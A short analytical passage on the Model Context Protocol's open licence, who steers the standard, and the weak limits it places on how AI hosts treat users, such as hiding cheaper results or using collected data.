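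MCP's open licence matters more than its committees for anyone who wants to build an advocate. A small company can use the specification without paying Anthropic or asking permission, and its agent can connect to any server that will admit it. If the maintainers took MCP in a harmful direction, others could copy it and develop their own version. That version would have little value unless services and popular hosts adopted it, so the largest hosts would still strongly influence which version survived.

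The standard puts much weaker limits on how an established host treats its own users. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that MCP creates no duty of loyalty and doesn't restrict the commercial use of data that agents collect. A host can follow every message format and still drop the cheapest hotel from its results. If the maintainers added an optional record of removed results, ChatGPT and Claude could omit it, just as clients were slow to display tool annotations. MCP already allows an advocate to keep such a record and show its users what a less open host leaves out.
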